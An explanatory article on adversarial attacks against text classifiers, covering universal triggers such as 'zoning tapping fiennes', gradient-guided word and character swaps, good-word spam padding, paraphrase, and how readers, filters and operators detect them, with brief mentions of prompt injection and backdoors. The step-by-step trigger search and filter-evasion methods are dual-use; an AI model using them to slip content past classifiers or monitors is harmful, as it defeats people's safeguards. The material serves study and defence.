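# Hard-to-detect adversarial attacks on text classifiers: universal triggers, synonym substitution and paraphrase

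## How a text classifier works and what it means to fool one

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from legitimate mail, social networks use them to find abusive comments, and some universities use them to try to tell machine-written essays from human ones. An adversarial attack on a classifier is a deliberate change to the text that makes the program choose the wrong label while a person would still choose the right one.

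Such attacks are older than today's language models. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first examples against spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently worked out how to compute misleading changes for neural networks, mostly with images in mind. Images are easier to attack than text because an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see. Letters can't be changed by small amounts, so nearly every change to a text is visible, the exception being characters that the screen does not display. The attacker therefore usually has to find a change that readers won't mind, such as a synonym, a reworded sentence or a short phrase at the front.

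How much harm these attacks do in practice depends on how often they succeed, whether they preserve the text's meaning, whether anyone notices the changes, and whether results on laboratory classifiers carry over to those in real use.

### One film review, from words to a probability

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a chapter of their language-processing textbook, work through a classifier small enough to check by hand. The input is a film review whose author found the film hokey and the writing second-rate but still enjoyed it, calling the cast great and the music a nice touch. The classifier reduces the review to six numbers, including counts of words on a positive list (3), words on a negative list (2) and first- and second-person pronouns (3). It multiplies each number by a weight, such as 2.5 for the positive count and −5.0 for the negative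 count, then adds the results and a constant to get a total, z, of 0.833. A function called the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any total to a number between 0 and 1. Here it gives 0.70, a 70% probability that the review is positive, and the classifier labels anything above 50% "positive".

A neural classifier first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. It then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers, in a table. Training sets these numbers, and tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so "great" lies closer to "terrific" than to "refrigerator". The network combines the vectors over many layers, so the contribution of "great" can depend on whether "not" comes before it. The last layer converts the result into one probability per label, using much the same calculation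 as in the film review but with learned features instead of hand-made counts.

Loss measures how wrong a prediction is. For classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the true label. If the film review's true label is "positive", the loss is −log 0.70, or 0.36. If the true label were "negative", the loss for the same prediction would be −log 0.30, or 1.2.

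Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the text to raise it. Both can use the gradient, a list of slopes showing how fast and in which direction the loss changes as each adjustable number increases slightly. In the toy classifier, the slope for each feature is the predicted probability minus the true label (1 for positive, 0 for negative), multiplied by the feature's weight. For the count of positive words, the slope is (0.70 − 1) × 2.5 = −0.75, so removing one positive word should add about 0.75 to the loss.

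Suppose the reviewer had praised the cast with a synonym of "great" that is missing from the list. The count drops from 3 to 2, the total from 0.833 to −1.667, and the probability of "positive" from 0.70 to 0.16. Changing one word flips the label, though any reader would still see the same opinion. The loss is now 1.8, more than the 1.1 that the gradient predicted, because a gradient is accurate only for tiny changes and swapping a word is never a tiny change. Attackers therefore use the gradient to shortlist edits, then test those edits on the classifier.

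In a neural classifier, the slopes apply to the vectors that represent the tokens. To estimate a replacement's effect, the attacker subtracts the old vector from the new one, multiplies each number in the difference by the matching number in the gradient, and adds up the products. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses this estimate in an attack that mainly changes single characters. One forward run and one backward run of the classifier give an estimate for every possible replacement at every position, whereas trial and error would need a separate run for each. In one of the paper's examples, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P in a news item about Soweto's hundredth birthday moved the prediction from "World" at 57% to "Sci/Tech" at 95%.

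### The two conditions

An altered text is an adversarial example when the classifier's prediction is wrong and the alteration has not changed the true label. The second condition is easy to forget because it mostly holds automatically in work on images. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) list three existing definitions. The first requires only that the prediction change, the second that it disagree with the true label of the altered input, and the third that it disagree with the true label of the original. They point out that the three nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the perturbation is small enough.

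For text, these definitions can give different results. Suppose an attacker replaces "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie", an example that Ebrahimi and colleagues use. A classifier that switches from "positive" to "negative" is correct, yet the edit would count as a successful attack under two of the definitions, because the prediction has changed and disagrees with the original label. Judging the prediction by the altered sentence's own label avoids that mistake, but if the classifier kept predicting "positive", it would be wrong about the new sentence, and the edit would count as an attack even though it had reversed the meaning. Requiring the prediction both to change and to be wrong for the altered sentence rules out both cases.

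Human readers usually decide what the true label is. Ebrahimi and colleagues had crowd workers label 600 news items, half of them altered by a few characters. Median accuracy fell only from 87.49% on the original items to 85.71% on the altered ones, which is decent evidence that small character edits preserve the true label. The test provides no evidence about word swaps.

A wrong prediction on an unaltered text is an ordinary error, and every classifier makes some. The *HotFlip* news classifier got 8.27% of its test items wrong before any attack. Tampering with a text does not always change the prediction. In *Evasion Attacks*, a teaching study, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) altered a small set of spam text messages by swapping characters, inserting spaces and adding a polite closing phrase, but none of the messages flipped from spam to legitimate. They fixed their edits in advance and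 did not search for ones that would work, so the result does not measure how the classifier would perform against a real attack.

A backdoor can look just like an adversarial attack from outside, because in both cases adding a certain phrase can make the classifier err. But an attacker plants a backdoor during training, typically by adding examples with the phrase to the training data so that the model learns to respond to it. NIST notes that this method requires the attacker to control both the training data and the text the classifier later receives. An adversarial example requires no tampering with training, because it exploits a weakness left by ordinary training. The same is true of a universal trigger, a single phrase that causes errors on almost any text.

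Prompt injection is possible when the classifier is a large language model that is given its task in words. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes a setup in which the model receives an instruction along with the text and answers in ordinary language, and a further step maps the answer to a label. In prompt injection, the text contains a new instruction about which label to return. This works because the application joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt. An adversarial example in the strict sense contains no instruction, and the model performs the original task but gets it wrong.

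### What the attacker can see

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights. This is part of what NIST calls white-box access, which means full knowledge of the system, including its training data and any defence in place. Researchers assume this access to find the worst case, although the assumption is unrealistic for most commercial services. Much of it does hold for a classifier whose weights anyone can download.

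With black-box access, the attacker can only submit text and see the output. If the service returns confidence scores, the attacker can delete one word at a time and see how the score changes. In the film review, deleting one of the pronouns lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.70 to 0.58, while deleting "great" lowers it to 0.16, so "great" is the word to work on. If the service returns only labels, deleting the pronoun still produces "positive" and the attacker learns almost nothing. The attacker can instead start with a clumsy alteration that flips the label and work back towards the original, keeping each step that leaves the label wrong. According to NIST, recent black-box methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries. That takes little computation, but a service that counts queries per user might well detect it.

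An attacker with no access to the target model can build the attack on a substitute model. The attack often transfers to the target, apparently because models trained for the same task have overlapping boundaries between labels.

Authors use these terms inconsistently. *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025), a study of sentiment classifiers for Bangla, describes one of its attacks as grey-box, although the attack uses neither gradients nor weights and finds important words by leaving each one out in turn. Under NIST's definitions, this is a black-box attack that uses the model's scores. A grey-box attacker would have partial knowledge of the model's internals, such as its architecture but not its parameters.

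### Counting successes

If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test texts correctly, its clean accuracy is 90%. If an attack then alters those 900 texts and causes errors on 720 of them, the attack success rate is 720 out of 900, or 80%. Accuracy under attack is the share of all the texts that the classifier still labels correctly, here 180 out of 1,000, or 18%. The 100 texts that were wrong from the start are excluded from the attack success rate but count as errors in accuracy under attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues state that accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate, which here is 0.90 × 0.20.

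Either figure alone can mislead, as two invented rivals to this classifier show.

| Classifier | Correct before attack | Turned into errors | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 720 | 80% | 18% |
| B | 600 | 420 | 70% | 18% |
| C | 500 | 350 | 70% | 15% |

Judged by accuracy under attack, A and B look equally fragile, although B had misclassified 400 texts before the attack. Judged by attack success rate, C looks more robust than A, but it classifies fewer texts correctly under attack. The choice of measure also affects how well a defence seems to work. When Ebrahimi and colleagues retrained their news classifier on altered texts, the attack success rate fell from 98.16% to 69.32%, which still seems high. If this rate covers only texts the classifier first got right, retraining raised accuracy under attack from about 2% to 28%.

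Both measures depend on how much the attacker may change, and neither checks the second condition. The usual formula compares the new prediction with the old label, so replacing "good" with "bad" counts as a success. For this reason, many studies report further quantities. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) lists the share of words changed, a similarity score between the two texts and the number of queries. It also calls accuracy under attack "accuracy" and accuracy on clean text "original accuracy", which can confuse readers comparing tables across papers.

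Detecting an attack requires other measures, such as perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a language model. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to each token. In an example from Minneker (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, the words "The students opened their" lead to "books" with probability 0.35 and to "refrigerator" with probability 0.0001. A text with many such improbable words has high perplexity. Ahmed and colleagues instead use "model perplexity" to mean a classifier's loss of confidence.

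The true positive rate is the share of targets that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent items that it flags. The spam classifier of Hummel and colleagues caught 66 of 71 spam messages, a true positive rate of 93%, and wrongly flagged 2 of 487 legitimate ones, a false positive rate of 0.4%. Lowering the threshold for an alarm raises both rates. AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It summarizes the trade-off in a single number, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. A detector can have a high AUC and still miss most attacks at the very low false positive rates that a mail service would tolerate.

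### The recurring test sets

Most of the published numbers come from a few public collections. SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contains single sentences from film reviews, commonly sorted into positive and negative. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, attacked two SST classifiers with clean accuracies of 86.4% and 89.6%. IMDB contains 50,000 complete reviews from the IMDB film website, also sorted into positive and negative. An attacker who may change a tenth of the words can replace about two in a typical SST sentence and twenty or more in an IMDB review.

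AG News contains 120,000 training items and 7,600 test items in four equal classes: World, Sports, Business, and Science/Technology. The classes overlap. A story about a technology company's profits could belong in Business or Science/Technology, so an attacker may need only a small edit to change its predicted class.

SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, consists of sentence pairs. The classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. "A woman is playing a violin on stage" entails "A woman is making music" and contradicts "The stage is empty". Wallace and colleagues altered only the second sentence of each pair, and their target classifiers scored between 84.7% and 86.8% on clean text. Adding a single word can change the correct answer far more easily here than in a film review, so the second condition needs the closest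 checking on SNLI. All four collections are more than ten years old, and the web text used to train language models since then probably includes much of their data, along with the labels.

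## What "hard to detect" means, and to whom

Attack success rate and accuracy under attack measure how often the classifier is wrong, but not whether anybody would notice that someone had tampered with the text. That depends on who is looking, and an attack that escapes one observer can be obvious to another. Three observers matter for text classifiers: a person reading the text, an automatic filter that examines a single text, and the operator of the service, whose staff and software can compare many texts and senders over time.

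### What each observer has to go on

A reader sees the text as the screen displays it, nearly always without the original. Researchers who alter images can show people both versions and ask whether they see any difference. That test is useless for text, where almost every change is visible, so Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, asked people how strongly they suspected that a computer had altered a sentence. Raters recruited online scored sentences from film reviews from 1 (very confident that no computer had altered the text) to 5 (very confident that one had). If only scores of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, raters suspected 27% of the altered sentences and 17% of the untouched ones. If every score above 1 counts, they suspected 71% and 61%, again a difference of ten percentage points.

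Raters' expectations also affect their scores. In a smaller survey, the researchers told raters that most of the sentences were altered. The mean score for altered sentences rose from 2.42 in the main survey to 2.64, but the score for untouched sentences rose more, from 2.05 to 2.42. The warning seems to have made people more suspicious of every sentence and slightly worse at telling the two kinds apart. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, add that noticing a change depends on how much time observers have and whether they want to find one. Someone skimming product reviews has little time or motivation to look for changes.

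A filter reads the stored characters, including any that the screen does not show. It may count rare words, compute perplexity or look for words that seem out of place in their context. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector of the last kind. A filter applies its checks consistently however many texts it processes, but each check catches only the kind of oddity it measures, and a filter that examines one text at a time cannot compare it with earlier ones.

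The operator can see patterns that appear only across many texts, such as one phrase arriving from a hundred accounts, but these patterns take time to form. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes an automated email fraud campaign that reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. An operator who needed half a day to recognise the pattern would have done so only after the mail had arrived.

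### Four attacks, three observers

Suppose a positive film review opens with "zoning tapping fiennes", one of the universal triggers that Wallace and colleagues found. Any reader can see that something is wrong, though some will assume it's a glitch. A filter can detect the trigger from word frequency alone. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) gives these words an average frequency of 14 in the film-review data, against 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews. An operator who has seen the phrase a few times can also search for it, so the attack succeeds only where nobody is checking.

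Song and colleagues built triggers that read more like English, such as "combined energy efficiency". The phrase is odd only because it opens a film review. Counting rare words is much less useful against these triggers, and perplexity can be misleading, since the fluent triggers had lower perplexity than the genuine text in the experiments on sentence pairs. A filter would have to check whether the phrase suits the subject. An attentive reader can do that, and raters called texts with fluent triggers natural 44% of the time, compared with 83% for genuine text. Fluency makes little difference to the operator, who still sees the same three words in front of unrelated reviews.

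A faithful paraphrase gives all three observers very little evidence of an attack. Readers can't tell that most of the words have changed, because they don't have the original. The filter finds no strange characters and perhaps no misplaced word, and Zhu and colleagues describe perplexity checks as unstable against attacks that preserve meaning. The operator sees one more ordinary message. This assumes that the paraphrase is faithful and well written, which an attacker's software cannot guarantee.

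Readers can't see an invisible character placed in the middle of a word. A program searching for that word misses it, and a classifier may receive unfamiliar fragments or, as *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) explains, a token that stands for "unknown". But a filter that looks for such characters can find them with few false alarms, because they rarely occur in ordinary mail. Operators can also notice mass use. When a phishing campaign adopted the trick in February 2026, Microsoft (2026) saw its daily count of such messages rise about sixtyfold overnight. The attack that people are least able to see is therefore among the easiest for a program to find, so calling one attack stealthier than another only makes sense if the observer is named.

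### Reuse and exposure

Universal triggers appeal to attackers because one search yields a phrase that works on any number of texts, but reusing the phrase also makes it easier to detect. Suppose an attacker puts the same fluent phrase into 10,000 messages in one day. If a filter that checks one text at a time passes the first message, repetition won't make it more likely to catch the last. But the service's operator can detect the attack by counting how often the phrase appears across all messages. If the phrase normally occurs once in a million messages and the service handles ten million a day, about ten messages would contain it on an ordinary day, compared with about 10,010 on the day of the attack. The operator can then block the phrase with a plain text search, though this would also block about ten innocent messages a day.

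Gilmer and colleagues argue that if an attacker's procedure does not depend on the defender's current model, it is a fixed source of texts, and the defender can collect samples and train a new model on them. Spam is a repeated game of this kind, in which defenders train on attacks that succeeded earlier. Gilmer and colleagues grant that a less noticeable attack may go undetected for longer. A fluent trigger may therefore remain useful for longer than a nonsense one, even though it is just as repetitive.

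Writing a fresh paraphrase for every message removes the repeated phrase, but the attacker has to search once per message. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) measured how many queries a search takes when the attacker sees only the classifier's label. They attacked BERT, a 2018 language model, which they had trained as a classifier. A word-swapping method called BERT-Attack got fake product reviews past it 95% of the time, averaging about 400 queries per review. At that rate, 10,000 reviews would take four million queries. Paraphrasing may take more or fewer queries than swapping words, so the figure indicates only the scale.

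An attacker can take a middle course by running k searches to find k different phrases, then using each phrase 10,000/k times. With 100 phrases, each one appears in 100 extra messages, still ten times the normal number in the example above.

If the attacker searches by querying the target itself, the operator can watch the search. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed storing each account's recent queries and raising an alarm when a new one is too close to several earlier ones, since a search keeps submitting slight variations of the same input. The operator cancels the account at each alarm, so the difficulty of an attack can be measured by the number of accounts it uses up. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary inputs would trigger an alarm. Their experiments used small images. Text may be harder, because people who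 revise a draft or send a newsletter also submit near-identical texts.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) showed that stateful defences face a trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms on innocent queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reported a defence with a true positive rate of 1.00 and a false positive rate of at most 0.06, again against attacks designed for images. At the upper end of that range, the defence would wrongly flag six in every hundred innocent queries, which is far too many for a large email service.

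None of this works if the attacker searches on their own substitute model, as Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. The attacker then needs computing time and risks finding that the result does not transfer to the target. *Q-FAKER* (2025) describes a similar approach, an attack that sends the target no queries while preparing the text. A message with unique wording still has a sender and usually contains a link. In the invisible-character campaign, Microsoft flagged over 99% of the messages through layers that did not depend on detecting the characters, including sender and link reputation.

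### Does an attack have to be imperceptible?

Much of the research has assumed that an attack must be hard for people to notice. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, argued that people and grammar checkers easily spot misspellings and broken syntax, so a practical attack must be unnoticeable as well as grammatical. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also treats imperceptibility as necessary, and relies on automatic substitutes for human judgement, which is slow and expensive to collect. "Imperceptible" can mean that the altered text looks almost the same as the original, as it might with a typo, or that it means the same, as it might with a synonym. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes these as visual and semantic imperceptibility.

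Chen, Gao and colleagues reject the requirement for attacks on real services. Someone posting abuse wants the filter to let the message through and the victim to understand it. In their example, a synonym attack on a vulgar sentence about a toaster changes "toaster" to "wassailer", which ruins the meaning. A cruder attack splits the swear word with a space and adds "peace" three times at the end. Any reader can see the tampering but still understand the insult. The researchers therefore prioritize fooling the filter, keeping the malicious meaning and using few queries over making small edits and keeping the wording fluent.

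To test this, they built an attack from such typing tricks and compared it with five published methods. On a collection of offensive tweets, it fooled the classifier 72% of the time with about 19 queries per text, while BERT-Attack managed 57% with 139. An older method that scrambles characters did better than either, at 85%. Human judges also scored whether the malicious meaning survived, with 2 as the maximum. On abusive posts, the typing-trick attack scored 1.98 and BERT-Attack 0.35. This is good evidence that people who post abuse don't need to hide their changes from readers. The evidence is much weaker for spam, a standard example of an attack that can work even if it looks odd, because no method exceeded 6.5% success on either of the two email collections.

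In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system that an attacker could fool only with an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling case. People who watch a pirated boxing match, for instance, don't mind if the picture is visibly cropped to evade a copyright detector, since they are on the pirate's side. Spammers have even more freedom because they can write a new advertisement from scratch, with no original to resemble.

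The opposing view is based on the fact that most malicious text is aimed at people. Tonni and colleagues mention fake reviews, which work only if readers don't dismiss them as machine-made, and phishing emails, whose recipients have often learned to look for bad writing. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people about reviews altered by nine word-swapping methods. The participants thought a computer had altered 60.3% of them, compared with 21.4% of the originals, according to Tonni and colleagues. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that existing attacks are impractical where people are involved.

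The 60.3% probably overstates what happens outside a survey, because the questionnaire explained computer alteration and then asked about it. Suspicion hurts the attacker only if it changes what the reader does. An insult with a stray space in it can still offend, but a fake review full of peculiar synonyms is unlikely to sell anything. Chen, Gao and colleagues concede that spam and fake news get a better response if they read naturally. Researchers still disagree about how much fluency an attacker would give up for a higher success rate or fewer queries, and the answer differs between a troll and a fraudster. Later work has not settled the question. *Q-FAKER*, for example, uses the security datasets that Chen, Gao and colleagues collected, but still scores its texts for similarity, fluency and grammar.

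A spammer can change almost anything as long as the offer remains readable, but a researcher testing whether a classifier understands synonyms must keep the meaning that determines the label. It matters less to the researcher whether readers would find the sentence suspicious, since a clumsy sentence with a clear meaning is still a fair test.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that hard-to-detect attacks badly degrade text classifiers in use depends on four premises:

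1. The attack works, meaning that it turns a substantial share of correct predictions into errors.
2. The true label survives, so a competent reader would give the altered text the same label as the original.
3. The relevant observer does not notice. This is whichever reader, filter or operator could stop the attack from achieving its purpose.
4. The result holds for systems in use, as well as for the classifiers that researchers train and attack themselves.

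The premises have to be true of the same texts, and separate percentages may not show whether they are. Dyrmishi and colleagues used only altered reviews that had already fooled a classifier, so all of them met the first premise. Participants gave these reviews the original label 72% of the time, as the second premise requires, and took them for unaltered text 40% of the time, as the third requires when the reader is the observer. Between 12% and 40% of judgements met both premises, depending on how much the two kinds of failure overlap. The same calculation gives 67% to 79% for unaltered reviews, so some of the loss comes from readers' ordinary mistakes.

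These figures come from sentiment classifiers running on their own. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) objects that researchers usually attack stand-alone models, while a real attacker has to get past the whole system that a company builds around its model. An attack that fools a laboratory spam classifier 80% of the time may still get very little spam delivered if the service also checks the sender and the links.

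## Universal triggers: one phrase that fools a classifier on almost any input

An attacker only has to find a universal trigger once. After that, anyone who has the phrase can paste it into new texts without querying the classifier or knowing how it works. It isn't obvious that such phrases should exist, since the texts they have to work on may share only their label.

### Why one phrase can work on many texts

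The simplest case is a linear classifier like the one for the film review, which adds up a fixed contribution from each word and labels the review "positive" if the total is above zero. Suppose four positive reviews have totals of +1, +2, +3 and +4, and an attacker finds three words that contribute −1.2 each. Adding all three words lowers any review's total by 3.6, so the totals become −2.6, −1.6, −0.6 and +0.4, and three of the four labels flip. The fourth review stays positive because its original total was high enough, but one more such word would flip it too.

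A phrase that contributes −c flips the label of every text whose total lies between 0 and c. The attacker only needs to find words with strongly negative weights and doesn't have to study individual texts.

In a neural network, a word's effect depends on the words around it rather than on a fixed weight. A trigger can still work on most texts if it shifts the prediction in the same direction in most contexts. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) had already found a similar effect in images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, they computed a single, barely visible pattern that made a classifier mislabel most of the photographs they added it to. They took this as a sign that the boundaries between labels have a similar shape around very different images.

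### Good words in spam

Spammers were using the linear version long before that. They padded their messages with words that filters treat as signs of legitimate mail. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how well this works against two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, which differ in how training sets the weights. They trained both on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding any words whose weights sum to −1 would therefore get half of the blocked spam through.

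Adding random dictionary words backfired because so many spammers already did it that the average dictionary word made a message look more like spam. Common English words helped, but it usually took more than a thousand of them. The best lists contained words that are frequent in ordinary writing and rare in spam. Without querying the filter, 112 such words were enough for naive Bayes and 149 for maximum entropy. Those two figures make the attack look slightly easier than it is, because the best source of words for one filter (old Reuters news) was the worst for the other, and a spammer who can't query the filter can't know which source to use.

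A spammer who can send test messages does much better. Lowd and Meek started with a legitimate message and changed it towards a spam message, one word at a time, until the filter called it spam. This gave them a message just over the threshold. They then added dictionary words to it one by one, and any word that made the filter call it legitimate again was a good word. Against the maximum entropy filter, about 4,300 queries produced a list from which 20 words were enough to get spam through. Further comparisons to find the strongest words took about 69,000 queries and reduced the number to 9. For the naive Bayes filter, the corresponding numbers were 59 and 29. The maximum entropy filter blocked more spam when nobody was attacking it, but it was easier to fool because it relied more heavily on individual words.

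Lowd and Meek found only frequent retraining to be an effective defence. Their attacks cut the amount of spam the filters blocked by 63% to 99.9%. After they retrained the filters on messages containing the good words, both blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the spammer in this test appears to have kept using the same list of good words. Lowd and Meek say they hope filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Phishing emails that hide harmless text from the reader still rely on the same principle.

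### Searching for a trigger with gradients

Wallace and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks, where the attacker has to search for good words using the gradient. They start with a set of texts D that share a label, pick a wrong label y′, and look for the trigger t that solves

minimise over t: the average, over all texts x in D, of L(y′, f(t; x)).

Here f(t; x) is the classifier's output for the text x with t in front of it. The loss L measures how far this output is from the wrong label the attacker wants, so a low value means the classifier confidently gives that label. An attack on a single text would use the same formula without the average.

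The search goes as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a length and starts with neutral words, such as "the the the". Longer triggers work better but are easier to notice.
2. The attacker puts the phrase in front of a batch of texts and computes the gradient of the loss for each word of the trigger, averaged over the batch.
3. For each position, the attacker uses the *HotFlip* estimate, the change in embedding multiplied by the gradient, to predict how much every word in the vocabulary would change the loss.
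4. The attacker runs the most promising candidates (20 per position for film reviews, 40 for sentence pairs) through the classifier and keeps the best. Beam search keeps several half-built phrases at once, in case the best first word doesn't belong to the best phrase.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 with new batches until the phrase stops improving.

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the current word sits at (0, 0), and the average gradient of the loss for the wrong label is (1, −2). The estimated change in loss is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = −1 for a candidate at (1, 1), −1 − 2 = −3 for one at (−1, 1), and +2 for one at (0, −1). The attacker wants this loss to fall, so the second candidate ranks first. The real drop may not be 3, so the fourth step tests the shortlist.

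Averaging the gradients makes the trigger universal. The gradient of (1, −2) could be the average of (3, −2) from one text and (−1, −2) from another. The first numbers have opposite signs and partly cancel, while the second numbers are the same, so the average keeps their full value. The search therefore favours words that push many texts in the same direction over words that have a large effect on just one.

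Wallace and colleagues found that beam search hardly helped against classifiers, and their word-level attacks kept only the best phrase at each step. Testing more candidates per position helped a great deal. When they restarted the search from other random phrases, it ended with about the same loss each time, so there must be many triggers of similar strength, and a service that blocks one leaves the attacker with plenty of others.

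The search uses the model's gradients and a supply of texts. *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can do without the texts. The method first uses the gradients to generate nonsense text that the classifier assigns to a class with high confidence, then searches for a trigger on that text. The resulting triggers were about as effective as those built from real data. The method still requires access to the model's embeddings, so it would not work directly against a commercial service that returns only scores, although the paper mentions such a service as motivation.

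### What the triggers did to the classifiers of 2019

Wallace and colleagues searched for each trigger on one part of a data set and measured its effect on another part. The sentiment classifiers were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. The rows for SNLI show the strongest single-word trigger against a network called ESIM.

| Texts attacked | Addition | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
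|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (SST) | three words | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| Negative film reviews (SST) | three words | 86.6% | 23.6% |
| Positive film reviews, second classifier | four characters | 89.1% | 51.5% |
| SNLI, entailment | one word | 89.5% | 0.03% |
| SNLI, neutral | one word | 84.6% | 0.5% |
| SNLI, contradiction | one word | 86.3% | 73.3% |

The trigger for positive reviews was "zoning tapping fiennes". Its attack success rate was about 66%, assuming it corrected none of the classifier's earlier mistakes. A one-word trigger reduced accuracy to 46%, and a ten-word trigger reduced it to 13%. On SNLI, each of the five best trigger words for entailment examples reduced the accuracy of all three classifiers to below 2%, but triggers mostly failed on contradiction examples.

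The researchers also attacked reading-comprehension models, which answer a question by selecting a stretch of a given paragraph. The attacker puts a phrase containing the desired answer in front of every paragraph, and the attack succeeds if the model returns exactly that answer. The phrases succeeded for 32% of "why" questions, 48% of "who", 44% of "when" and 47% of "where". Adding only the desired answer, without the rest of the phrase, fooled the model on 29% of "when" questions, where that answer was "january 2014", but on fewer than 1% of "why" questions. When the researchers cut each question down to its first word, such as "when?", the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time. The model evidently selected answers of the right type that were close to words that usually surround such answers.

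### Whether the true label survives

A trigger leaves the original text intact, so adding one should preserve the label more easily than replacing words. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried *HotFlip* on whole words in film reviews, allowing only replacements with similar embeddings and the same part of speech. One or two replacements fooled the classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. These restrictions don't apply to added words, but added words can also change the meaning.

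For this reason Wallace and colleagues barred their search from using words on a published list of sentiment words. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) let the same search use such words, and it returned "sucks lifeless lifeless", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 9%. Choosing words at random and keeping the most damaging ones worked almost as well, reducing accuracy to 11% with "pointless sooooo lifeless". The search barely needed the gradient, because English has many words that a sentiment classifier is right to count as negative. A reader who finds "sucks lifeless lifeless" in front of a rave review could reasonably call the text mixed, whereas "zoning tapping fiennes" expresses no opinion about the film. The drop to 29.1% is therefore better evidence of a flaw in the classifier than the drop to 9%.

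Singla and colleagues report that the trigger "useless endurance useless" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%. They write that they removed sentiment words from the vocabulary, but "useless" is itself a sentiment word, so the removal can't have been complete.

Triggers are harder to evaluate on SNLI's sentence pairs because they may change the correct answer. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (Verma and Agarwal, 2024) gives the example of a woman buying food from a street vendor. Adding the trigger "nobody" turns the second sentence into "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside". The experiment counts "contradiction" as an error, but a reader might well take the sentence as a denial that anyone bought anything and give the same answer.

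In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) tested how much of the triggers' effect comes from such changes of meaning. Their classifier decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. The ordinary search often found negations such as "nothing" and "nowhere", which made up 8 of its 18 best triggers. On supported claims, ten triggers aimed at "refutes" reduced the classifier's average F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, from 0.938 to 0.060. The researchers then added a second model to the search to keep the altered claim close in meaning to the original. Only one of the 18 best triggers was now a negation, and the average F1 fell only to 0.702, about a quarter of the earlier drop. That fraction is rough because the second model also makes mistakes, but it suggests that much of the triggers'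 apparent success on this kind of task comes from changing the right answer.

The contradiction examples in SNLI may offer the fairest test, because adding "joyously", the strongest trigger there, to the front of a false statement leaves it false. The five best words for this class lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points on average for ESIM and by 18 and 19 points for the two other classifiers. These drops show a real weakness, but a much smaller one than the near-zero accuracies for entailment suggest.

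### "Nobody" and the training data

A single word can have so much power over a model that is supposed to compare two sentences because of how people wrote the data. Crowd workers for SNLI saw a photo caption and wrote three new sentences, one that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers took shortcuts. To write a false sentence, many of them negated the caption or claimed that somebody busy was asleep. Many captions described dogs, so cats became a sign of contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair. It was right 67% of the time, though without the first sentence it should have done no better than guessing, which gives 34%.

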